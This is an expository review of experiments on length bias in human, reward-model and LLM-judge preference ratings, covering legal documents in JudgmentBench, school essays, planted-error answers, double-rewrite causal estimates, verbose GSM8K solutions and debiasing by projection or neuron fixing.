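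Bharadwaj and colleagues count it as an error when a reward model disagrees with the human majority. The model's preference for longer versions did not seem to come directly from its training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the correlation between length and the preferred answer was about the same as among the human judges in the experiment. Singhal and colleagues had found a similar mismatch on WebGPT, where the reward model favored longer answers strongly although the labels favored them only weakly.

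The researchers tried to correct the models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds constructed pairs to the training data. They had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answers from existing preference pairs, then trained the reward models to score the original preferred answers above the lengthened ones. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the models favoured longer versions 15.2 percentage points less often (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7). A second round of training, which combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, reduced the rate from 60.1% to 45.2%. It also lowered performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9%.

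Retraining brought the models' overall rate closer to the human rate but hardly increased their agreement with people on individual pairs. With the length pairs alone, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Switching verdicts regardless of content could have reduced disagreement as much. People preferred the short version in two-thirds of pairs, so if 15 verdicts in every 100 had switched at random from the long version to the short one, about ten switches would have created agreement and five would have removed it, reducing disagreement by five points. Retraining made the models choose the longer answer less often, but there is no sign that it made them better at identifying which longer answers people dislike.

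### When the weaker document is the longer one

In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared legal work such as client emails, draft clauses and analyses of court orders, which are harder to compare than short chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document, under a prompt that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one, and in 99.3% of the original comparisons the longer document was also the better one.

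A lawyer who always picked the longer document would therefore have reproduced the intended ranking almost perfectly. The lawyers reproduced it only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't always picking the longer one. They also chose the better document about as often in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). But they may have noticed which document was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was. The original pairs could not show whether this happened, because the better document was almost never the shorter one.

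The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where w_E is the word count of the excellent document and w_B that of the original weaker one. If the excellent document has 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the target is 2,800. The weaker document was 800 words shorter and is now 800 words longer.

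Models often miss a requested length, so the researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target (2,660 to 2,940 words for a target of 2,800) and longer than the excellent document. Otherwise they adjusted the request and tried again. If the first attempt had 2,500 words, they would multiply the requested 2,800 by 2,800/2,500, or 1.12, and ask for 3,136.

Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. For each new judgment, the same lawyer had compared the original versions in the first round.

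| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document wins, original lengths | Excellent document wins, reversed lengths | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

After the reversal, the lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker document more often than not. To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, *JudgmentBench* uses a simple model. Let L be the number of percentage points that a document gains from being the longer one, and Q the excellent document's advantage from everything else. The model assumes that being shorter costs the excellent document as much as being longer had helped it, and that Q stays the same:

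$$p_{\text{before}} = 50 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 50 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q, and adding them removes L:

$$L = \frac{70.3 - 43.7}{2} = 13.3, \qquad Q = \frac{70.3 + 43.7}{2} - 50 = 7.0$$

The excellent document's original win rate was 20.3 percentage points above chance. In this model, 13.3 of those points are associated with length (L, 95% interval 5.7 to 20.5) and 7.0 with other differences (Q, 95% interval 0.7 to 13.2), so the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time if the two were equally long. The share of the original advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 5.8% to 56.5%, so length might account for less than half of the advantage or nearly all of it. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they allow for differences between the twelve lawyers but not for many judgments concerning the same task.

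*JudgmentBench* states that L does not measure length bias. To reach the target word count, the model had to write a whole new document, often more than twice as long as the one it replaced. It may have added useful analysis, or it may have stretched thin material and made the document worse. Q would change in either case.

Extending the model slightly shows how much this matters. Suppose the new versions were better, by enough to lower the excellent document's win rate by 10 points regardless of length. Subtracting those 10 points from the 26.6-point difference between the two win rates leaves 16.6 for length. L is then 8.3 and Q is 12.0, so length accounts for less than half of the original advantage. If the new versions were worse by the same amount, L is 18.3 and Q is only 2.0. The lawyers' votes are consistent with both of these cases and with the original model.

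Two additions would help isolate the effect of length. Lawyers could judge rewrites of the weaker document at its original length, which would show how much verdicts change when only the wording is new. Someone could also pad the weaker document by hand, as Goldberg and colleagues did with reviews, keeping its legal content fixed.

### Essays with equal scores

Rewriting always risks changing more than length. Researchers can instead select existing texts that differ in length but that experts judged equal in quality. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, did this with English essays that German and Swiss school students had 30 minutes to write. Trained raters for the organization that runs the TOEFL, an English test, had already scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers chose 45 essays, five for each combination of three scores and three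 lengths. They then asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine essays each on the same scale.

| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees gave longer essays lower ratings, mainly when the essays were weak. This surprised the researchers, because teachers in two earlier studies had given longer texts higher grades. The researchers suggest that language teachers may associate longer texts with more mistakes.

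Another explanation, which Fleckenstein and colleagues also discuss, is that the experts who set the standard may themselves have rewarded length. Suppose they added half a point to long essays and took half a point off short ones. A long essay with a score of 3 would then deserve 2.5 for everything except its length, and a short essay with the same score would deserve 3.5. A trainee who ignored length would rate the short essay a full point higher, and so would appear to penalize length.

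The researchers' analysis of the larger collection these essays came from makes this plausible. Among 2,389 essays, word count explained a further 24% of the variation in expert scores after the researchers allowed for students' English proficiency and background. But this result is correlational, and their measure of proficiency did not capture every skill that goes into an essay. Fleckenstein and colleagues themselves think trainees are unlikely to be less biased than trained raters. They regard the experts' response to length as partly justified, because a student who writes more in a 30-minute test may be more fluent. The same response would make less sense for emails, where readers want brevity.

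The experiment shows that the trainees and the experts treated length differently, but not which group was wrong. The selected essays were also unusual, because only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were both long and weak, and only 22 were both short and strong.

### Long answers with planted errors

Factual errors provide a firmer standard than an expert's overall score. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some about 100 words long and some about 50, and planted errors in many of them. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for dealing with stress. Crowd workers, and a smaller group of annotators with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores. A difference of 400 points corresponds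 to odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Expert annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, about three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, about three major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers and experts both preferred the long answer when both answers were correct. The ratings imply that it would win about 67% of the time with crowd workers and 68% with experts. This preference is not necessarily an error, because a 100-word answer can include more useful detail than a 50-word one, and Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included the level of detail.

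Crowd workers and experts differed in how they treated serious errors. A long answer with about three of them would beat a short correct answer 58% of the time among crowd workers, but only 31% of the time among experts. Judged by accuracy, the crowd workers were wrong, and length was not the only reason. Even when both answers were long, they would pick the correct one over the one with major errors only 59% of the time, so they often missed the errors or didn't mind them. The expert figures are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

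### Whether judges read long answers to the end

A judge who stops halfway through a long answer can see how long it is but cannot know whether the rest is useful or repetitive. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people read while choosing between two chatbot answers. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the answers averaged about 136 words.

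Participants rested the mouse on about 55% of the words in the answers. Even people who read a whole answer would not reach 100%, because they pass quickly over words like "the". But participants skipped more words towards the end of the answers, and more of the answer they went on to reject, so many seem to have decided before they finished reading.

The recordings suggest that both useful information and padding near the end of an answer may go unread, but they don't prove that length swayed the judges. People may stop reading a poor answer because they have already seen enough to reject it, and those who read less were no more likely to disagree with other judges. Having to uncover the text with a mouse may also have encouraged skipping.

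The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had much more to read. They spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute. The median difference in length between the two documents was about 595 words. Each lawyer compared three documents in three pairs, so the later comparisons required less reading, but at that pace they would still have had time to read only about 1,400 words across all three documents. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

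### Testing for error by asking judges to reconsider

When both answers are accurate, researchers have no answer key like the one Steyvers and colleagues used, but they could ask the judges to reconsider their preferences. Suppose judges compare short answers with padded versions and pick the padded version 62% of the time. The researchers then mark every sentence that repeats something, let the judges reread both answers without a time limit, and ask them to choose again. If they now pick the padded version 45% of the time, many of their first choices look like errors by their own standards.

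The experiment would need a control group that rereads the same answers without the repetition marks, because people change their minds for many reasons. If preference for the padded version falls from 62% to 58% in the control group and from 62% to 45% in the group that sees the marks, the marks account for 13 of the 17 points. Marking a sentence as a repetition may also suggest that repetition is bad. To check for this, researchers could show another group neutral labels, such as matching colours for sentences with the same content, and compare the results.

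Judges who still choose the padded answer may want the repetition, as a language learner might. Asking them for their reasons would help show whether they do. A judge may say that hearing the point twice makes it easier to follow, but the preference rests on a false belief if the judge says the longer answer contains more information and cannot name anything the short one lacks.

None of these experiments asked people to reconsider an unchanged pair. The returning lawyers in *JudgmentBench* saw a new document each time, so a changed vote could reflect either the new text or second thoughts. The significance of a reversal on rereading would also depend on how carefully the answer deserves to be read. Someone who glances at a chatbot's reply while cooking may never read it as closely as a judge does in a second round, so the judge's second verdict may not reflect what serves that person best.

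## Experiments in which reward models score rewritten answers

Reward models are easier to test than people because they can score thousands of answers in minutes, process each one in full, and give the same text the same score every time. But a language model that rewrites an answer to change its length usually changes other things too, and any of those changes may affect the score.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of itself

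RATE, Reber and colleagues' method, deals with this by rewriting every answer twice. It is easiest to understand alongside the two simpler comparisons it replaces.

Take a dataset in which each answer y_i is either long (w_i = 1) or short (w_i = 0), and let R(y_i) be the score that a reward model gives it for its prompt. The naive estimate of the length effect is the raw comparison of the two groups' average scores:

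$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(y_i)$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of long and short answers. This includes the effect of anything else that differs between the groups, such as typos.

The next step up is to have a language model rewrite each answer to the opposite length and compare the result with the original. Write Re(y, 1) for the longer version of y and Re(y, 0) for the shorter version. The single-rewrite difference, always long minus short, is

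$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} R(y_i) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is long} \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(y_i) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is short} \end{cases}$$

The original answer and its rewrite respond to the same question in much the same way. But GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, also corrects typos and tidies formatting without being asked, and only the rewrite has these changes.

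RATE therefore has GPT-4o change the rewrite back to the original length, and compares the two rewrites with each other. The average over the long answers estimates the effect on treated answers (ATT), and the average over the short answers estimates the effect on untreated ones (ATU):

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\big[R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0))\big]$$

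$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\big[R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0))\big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

These formulas do not use the scores of the original answers. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### How typo correction cancels

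To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They then put typos into the reviews that start with a vowel and left the others clean, so that the two kinds of review differed in quality. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, gave two of the reviews these scores:

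| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o was supposed to change only how the first review began, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The single-rewrite difference is therefore −2.0, which makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score. The second rewrite restores the vowel but leaves the typos corrected. It also scores −5.6, so the double-rewrite difference is 0. For the two reviews together, the naive estimate is −2.4, the single-rewrite average is −1.0 and the double-rewrite average is −0.05.

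The full dataset showed the same pattern. As the researchers raised the percentage of words with typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. They divide an answer's features into the attribute under study, W, features that rewriting leaves alone, Z (such as the topic), and features that rewriting may change, ξ (such as typos and formatting).

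One assumption is that the rewriter replaces ξ with a new value from a fixed distribution, which does not depend on the original ξ and is the same for rewrites in both directions. A rewriter that corrects every typo satisfies this, but one that corrects only half of them does not, because the number left depends on how many there were, and a second rewrite would halve it again.

The other is about the reward model, whose score must be a sum of two separate parts:

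$$R(x,y) = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$$

This means that a typo costs as much in a long answer as in a short one. For a long answer, let ξ′ be the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$E\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi'')\big] - E\big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi')\big] = R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$$

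The ξ terms cancel because both come from the same distribution. The same argument works for short answers. If scores are bounded and the answers are an independent sample, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The same assumptions show how far off a single rewrite can be. With equal numbers of long and short answers, its expected value is the true effect plus

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[R_\xi \mid W=1] - E[R_\xi \mid W=0]\big)$$

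A single rewrite removes only half of the error from differences in typos and formatting between the two groups. In the example, typos lower the score by 2 points and occur in only one group, so the error is −1.

### How much of the length effect remains

The first test on length used a sentiment classifier, a small model that rates how positive a text is. Length should hardly affect its output. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from half in the first sample to all in the last. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, so length seemed to make reviews more positive. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below it.

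Reber and colleagues then applied the method to FsfairX and other leading reward models, using film reviews and ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to requests for simple explanations. The naive estimates of the length effect were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model that the games company NCSOFT built to correct FsfairX's biases, including length. Its improvement on length was smaller than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalize complex answers.

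The paper prints nine randomly chosen ELI5 answers with their scores. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all nine, by 0.018 on average. With two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five of the nine, and the average difference is 0.0006. Nine answers are too few to estimate an effect, but they show where the difference between the methods comes from. One answer about video games begins, without a capital letter, "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". It scores 0.117, and GPT-4o's longer version, which is written in tidier prose, scores 0.155. When GPT-4o shortens that version, the score falls only to 0.147, so most of the gain does not depend on the added length. It must come from the better prose or from information kept in the shortened version.

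### Lengthening and shortening make different errors

Typos are a convenient example because GPT-4o corrects them whatever else it has to change. Length is harder to change because a longer answer needs new text and a shorter one requires deciding what to leave out. The instruction in these experiments was to make the answer longer or shorter, by an unspecified amount, and change nothing else.

Let e_L be the average effect on the score of the incidental changes that come with lengthening, and e_S that of the changes that come with shortening. For long and short originals alike, the double-rewrite difference then has the expected value

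$$E[\delta_i] = \text{true effect} + e_L - e_S$$

Suppose that greater length raises a reward model's score by 0.5, that lengthening an answer also adds stilted phrases, which lower the score by 0.3, and that shortening an answer also tightens the prose, which raises the score by 0.2. The estimated effect of length is then 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. A larger sample would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

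One of the nine ELI5 answers contains an error of this kind. It explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, and includes a placeholder where a web link used to be. GPT-4o's longer version keeps the placeholder, but the shortened rewrite of that version drops it. The original scores 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the shortened version 0.138. The longer text is therefore better by 0.013 under the single-rewrite method and worse by 0.011 under the double-rewrite method. Some of that 0.011 may be a penalty for the placeholder. The second rewrite also doesn't restore the original length, since the answer goes from about 71 words to 117 and then to 56.

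The sentiment test would probably miss such errors. A dead link or a stilted phrase hardly changes how positive a review sounds, so e_L and e_S are both close to zero for a sentiment classifier, even if they are not for a reward model. Varying the correlation between length and sentiment would not reveal the errors either, because e_L − e_S does not depend on that correlation.

The additivity assumption may fail too. GPT-4o turned one answer's run-on list of the advantages of solid-state drives into bullet points. If bullet points add 0.1 to the reward of a short answer and 0.3 to that of a long one, the length effect is 0.2 larger among formatted answers than among unformatted ones. RATE then measures the effect among answers that GPT-4o has polished, not among the Reddit posts in the dataset. The effect among polished answers may be more useful to a developer whose policy produces such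 answers.

The evidence is therefore strong that naive comparisons exaggerate the length effect, but the size of the remaining effect depends on how GPT-4o lengthens and shortens answers.

### Correct and incorrect answers to maths problems

RATE measures how much length changes a score, but not whether that change is an error. Fein and colleagues address this by using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation, context and detail at each step while keeping the final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

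Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, once with the concise version and once with the verbose one. Fein and colleagues hold that length should make no difference when correctness is fixed, so that extra words alone never cause a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. By this standard, a model's accuracy should be the same with both versions. The standard does not require a reward model to ignore length everywhere.

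| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long. It reaches 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is verbose only because it prefers longer text. The four newer models are much better at identifying correct solutions, but their accuracy drops when the correct solution is long. On at least a quarter of the problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one without the extra words but below it with them.

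Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have taught the models to score wrong short answers above correct long ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without the curation. The rewriting could also have contributed. A small model added about 300 words to each solution, and if it introduced confusing or mistaken steps, those could have lowered the solution's score.

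The standard also requires only that the verbose and concise solutions both score above the incorrect one. A reward model can score the verbose solution well below the concise one and still pass, which leaves room for a genuine preference for brevity.

### Removing the length direction

The same pairs can be used to correct a reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its final hidden state h. Fein and colleagues average these states over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p along which the two kinds of solution differ. They then remove from every hidden state whatever lies along that direction, an operation known as null-space projection:

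$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, wᵀh, and that wᵀp = 0.4. If a verbose solution has pᵀh = 3 and a concise one has pᵀh = 1, the verbose one gains (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8 from this direction. After the projection, both have zero along p, so the advantage disappears. If wᵀp is −0.4, the reward model penalizes verbosity by 0.8, and the projection removes the penalty. The researchers do not need to know beforehand whether a model rewards or penalizes verbosity.

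On new GSM8K solutions, DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is close to its accuracy with concise ones. Accuracy with verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B gained 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy with concise solutions hardly changed for the newer models.

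A single direction in the models' hidden states seems to hold most of the information about verbosity in these pairs. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using these states, and it was almost perfect for the four newer models. After they removed one direction, a new classifier did little better than chance on AllenAI-Llama-8B but still ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Smaller models may spread the same information over several directions.

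A correction learned from school maths could make reward models less accurate on other tasks. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the correction, and the largest losses were for DeBERTa (2.2 points) and AllenAI-Llama-8B (1.9 points). The researchers had decided in advance to accept any loss of less than five points, which is generous because only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

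They also tried best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 attempts at each of 807 GSM8K questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the picks, averaged over five reward models, from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average for the other four reward models stayed at 69.4%.

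Open-ended prompts have no answer key and no obvious way to make a matched pair of correct answers. So for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from natural answers, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. They compared the answers picked by the corrected and uncorrected reward models using a length-adjusted win rate. The corrected picks had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the five models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the win rate was only 46.2%, even though the correction had brought the correlation between score and length closer to zero.

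The failure may be partly due to how the researchers built this direction. As in the naive comparison, the longest and shortest natural answers to a prompt differ in content as well as length. The direction between them may therefore carry information about quality, and removing it would make the reward model's picks worse. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure where nobody can verify the answers.

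### When removing length makes answers worse

Whether a correction helps also depends on the policy that a developer trains with it. Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the GSM8K experiment, prove this with a simple model. The reward model adds up three features of an answer (length, confidence and quality), and a correction removes length from the sum. The features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, average quality then changes by

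$$\Delta J = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

The correction improves quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, which makes the covariance negative, but lowers quality if they tend to be better because they contain useful detail. With β = 1, a covariance of −0.5 gives a gain of 0.5, and a covariance of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5. A test on a fixed set of answers gives the same results in both cases, because the reward model and the test set are the same.

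Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" to mean a loss of quality that occurs without the policy exploiting another irrelevant feature instead. They distinguish two causes. The correction may have removed too much, in which case a weaker version would work, or length may have carried real information about quality, in which case weakening the correction generally does not solve the problem. To identify the cause, they suggest applying the correction at several strengths and measuring answer quality at each. The length projection has been tested only at full strength, so the cause of AllenAI-Llama-8B's failure on AlpacaEval remains unknown.

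### Fixing individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) changed individual neurons, the numbers a model computes in its intermediate layers, instead of removing a direction. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, through a reward model and calculated how strongly each neuron's value correlated with the length of the answer. They selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, and did the same for four other features: the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. When the reward model scored a new answer, they set each selected neuron to its median value over the 500 examples.

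They describe the resulting comparison of answers x₁ and x₂ as a controlled direct effect:

$$\text{CDE} = r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

Here m* stands for the fixed values of the selected neurons. This method tries to hold the reward model's internal representation of length constant while content varies, whereas a padded pair holds content constant and varies length. The method works only if the selected neurons encode length and no aspect of answer quality. The researchers chose neurons that correlate with length in natural answers, so some may respond to completeness or detail, which tend to come with length.

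The researchers tested two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM, and compared their method with a penalty of 0.001 points per character. They measured accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. They also used the reward models to label new pairs for training.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | Longer answer preferred in new labels |
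|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| GRM with length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 25.7% |
| GRM with fixed neurons | 90.2% | 89.4% | 51.7% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 41.1% |
| FsfairX with fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 63.4% |

As Shinoda and colleagues emphasize, their method avoids the penalty's trade-off of improving results on one kind of pair at the expense of the other, but it had little effect on FsfairX. The 17-point gap between the two kinds of pair remained, and the new labels favoured longer answers as often as before. The researchers suggest this is because their automatic search for the best settings selected only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

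Policies trained on the new labels had mixed results. With GRM's labels, fixing the neurons raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, but lowered a Gemma model's from 57.2% to 56.6%. The Llama model's answers did not get shorter, so its improvement did not come from brevity, but may have come from the other four features or from chance.

Most of the neurons that correlate with length are in the early layers of both models, where models tend to register surface features of a text. The direction that Fein and colleagues remove is in the final layer, where information about length has had more opportunity to mix with judgments of quality.

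### Why the estimates differ

These studies seem to contradict each other. Depending on the study, reward models favour length, hardly respond to it, or penalize it. Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, as the contrast between DeBERTa and the newer models shows. But Fein and colleagues measured the same five models in four ways, and those results disagree too.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct solution is verbose | Correlation of score and length, GSM8K attempts | Correlation, AlpacaEval answers | Correlation, RewardBench2 answers |
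|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 points | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 points | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 points | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 points | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

All five models appear to favour long answers in the last column, but four of the five appear to penalize length in the first. The RewardBench2 correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it also reflects differences between the prompts. If requests for essays produce long, high-scoring answers and unsafe requests produce short, low-scoring ones, length and score will correlate even in a model that ignores length. The GSM8K and AlpacaEval correlations compare answers to the same prompt, and for the newer models they are much closer to zero.

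The first two columns both concern GSM8K, but one covers rewrites and the other covers natural attempts. The natural attempts stay within the model's usual range of lengths, while the rewrites are nearly three times as long as the originals and full of unnecessary explanation. A reward model's scores may not depend on length within the natural range but still drop for answers far outside it. Zhao and colleagues' curves, which flatten and sometimes turn down for the longest answers, suggest the same.

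The type of text also affects the results. GPT-4o can greatly improve the writing in a rough Reddit post, which inflates single-rewrite estimates, while a model's solution to a maths problem is already tidy. Rewriting short chatbot answers, like those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, can add new facts, which a reward model may value.

FsfairX appears in two of the studies. Reber and colleagues found that most of its apparent length effect disappears with double rewriting, while Shinoda and colleagues found it much less accurate when the better answer is the shorter one. Both findings can be true, because the pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder, for instance if the longer answer is fluent but contains a subtle mistake. The gap in accuracy would then exaggerate the effect of length, as naive estimates do.

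The studies also differ in what they count as an error. *One Bias After Another* counts length as a bias when it changes how often a correct answer loses to an incorrect one. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a stricter test. It takes 300 good answers, compares rewrites of each that differ in length but not content, and treats a consistent preference for the longer rewrite as length bias. A reward model that scores the padded egg answer above the short one would show length bias on such a test, but the GSM8K standard would not count that preference as an error because both answers give the right time for the egg.

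## Experiments that separate information from padding in language-model judges

When a model judge picks the longer of two answers, that answer may contain more information or only more words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these cases by dividing an answer's quality into a part that depends on length and a part that does not.

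### Desirability and information mass

They call the part that does not depend on length desirability, and the part that does information mass. For an answer z to an instruction x, and a judge e, quality is some function of the two:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) = f\big(D_e(z \mid x),\; H_e(z \mid x)\big)$$

Desirability, D, is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, which depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass, H, is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, using a formula that John von Neumann developed for quantum mechanics. Roughly, more varied text has a higher value, so repeating a paragraph adds words but no information mass.

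Entropy does not depend on whether the information is true or useful, so an egg answer with five invented facts could have more information mass than one with two correct facts. In this scheme the invented facts should lower desirability instead, but Hu and colleagues do not measure desirability separately. They vary it by instructing a model to write better or worse answers and look for the effect in the win rate. A win rate measures something close to a judge's probability of accepting an answer, so desirability affects the win rate partly by definition.

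### Concise, detailed and repeated answers

In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in several ways. The same version of GPT-4 then compared each answer with the one it had written without any special instruction.

| Kind of answer | What it contains | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Only the most crucial points | 16.0% |
| Detailed | All relevant aspects, covered thoroughly | 65.8% |
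| Copy-pasted | The ordinary answer three times over | Below 50% |
| Verbose | Trivia, unrelated details and anecdotes | Well below 50% |
| Toxic | Insults and an aggressive tone | Well below 50% |
| Logical | Clear steps from assumptions to conclusions | Above 50% |

The last four kinds had about the same entropy as the ordinary answers, so Hu and colleagues attribute those answers' wins and losses to desirability. The concise and detailed answers differed in entropy, and those with higher entropy won more often. The researchers conclude from this that length affects the judge mainly through information.

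The verbose answers bring in new material, so they do not test padding. The prompt told GPT-4 to go off topic, and an answer full of anecdotes can match an ordinary one in entropy while containing much less information about the question. The verbose answers may have lost because they informed the reader less.

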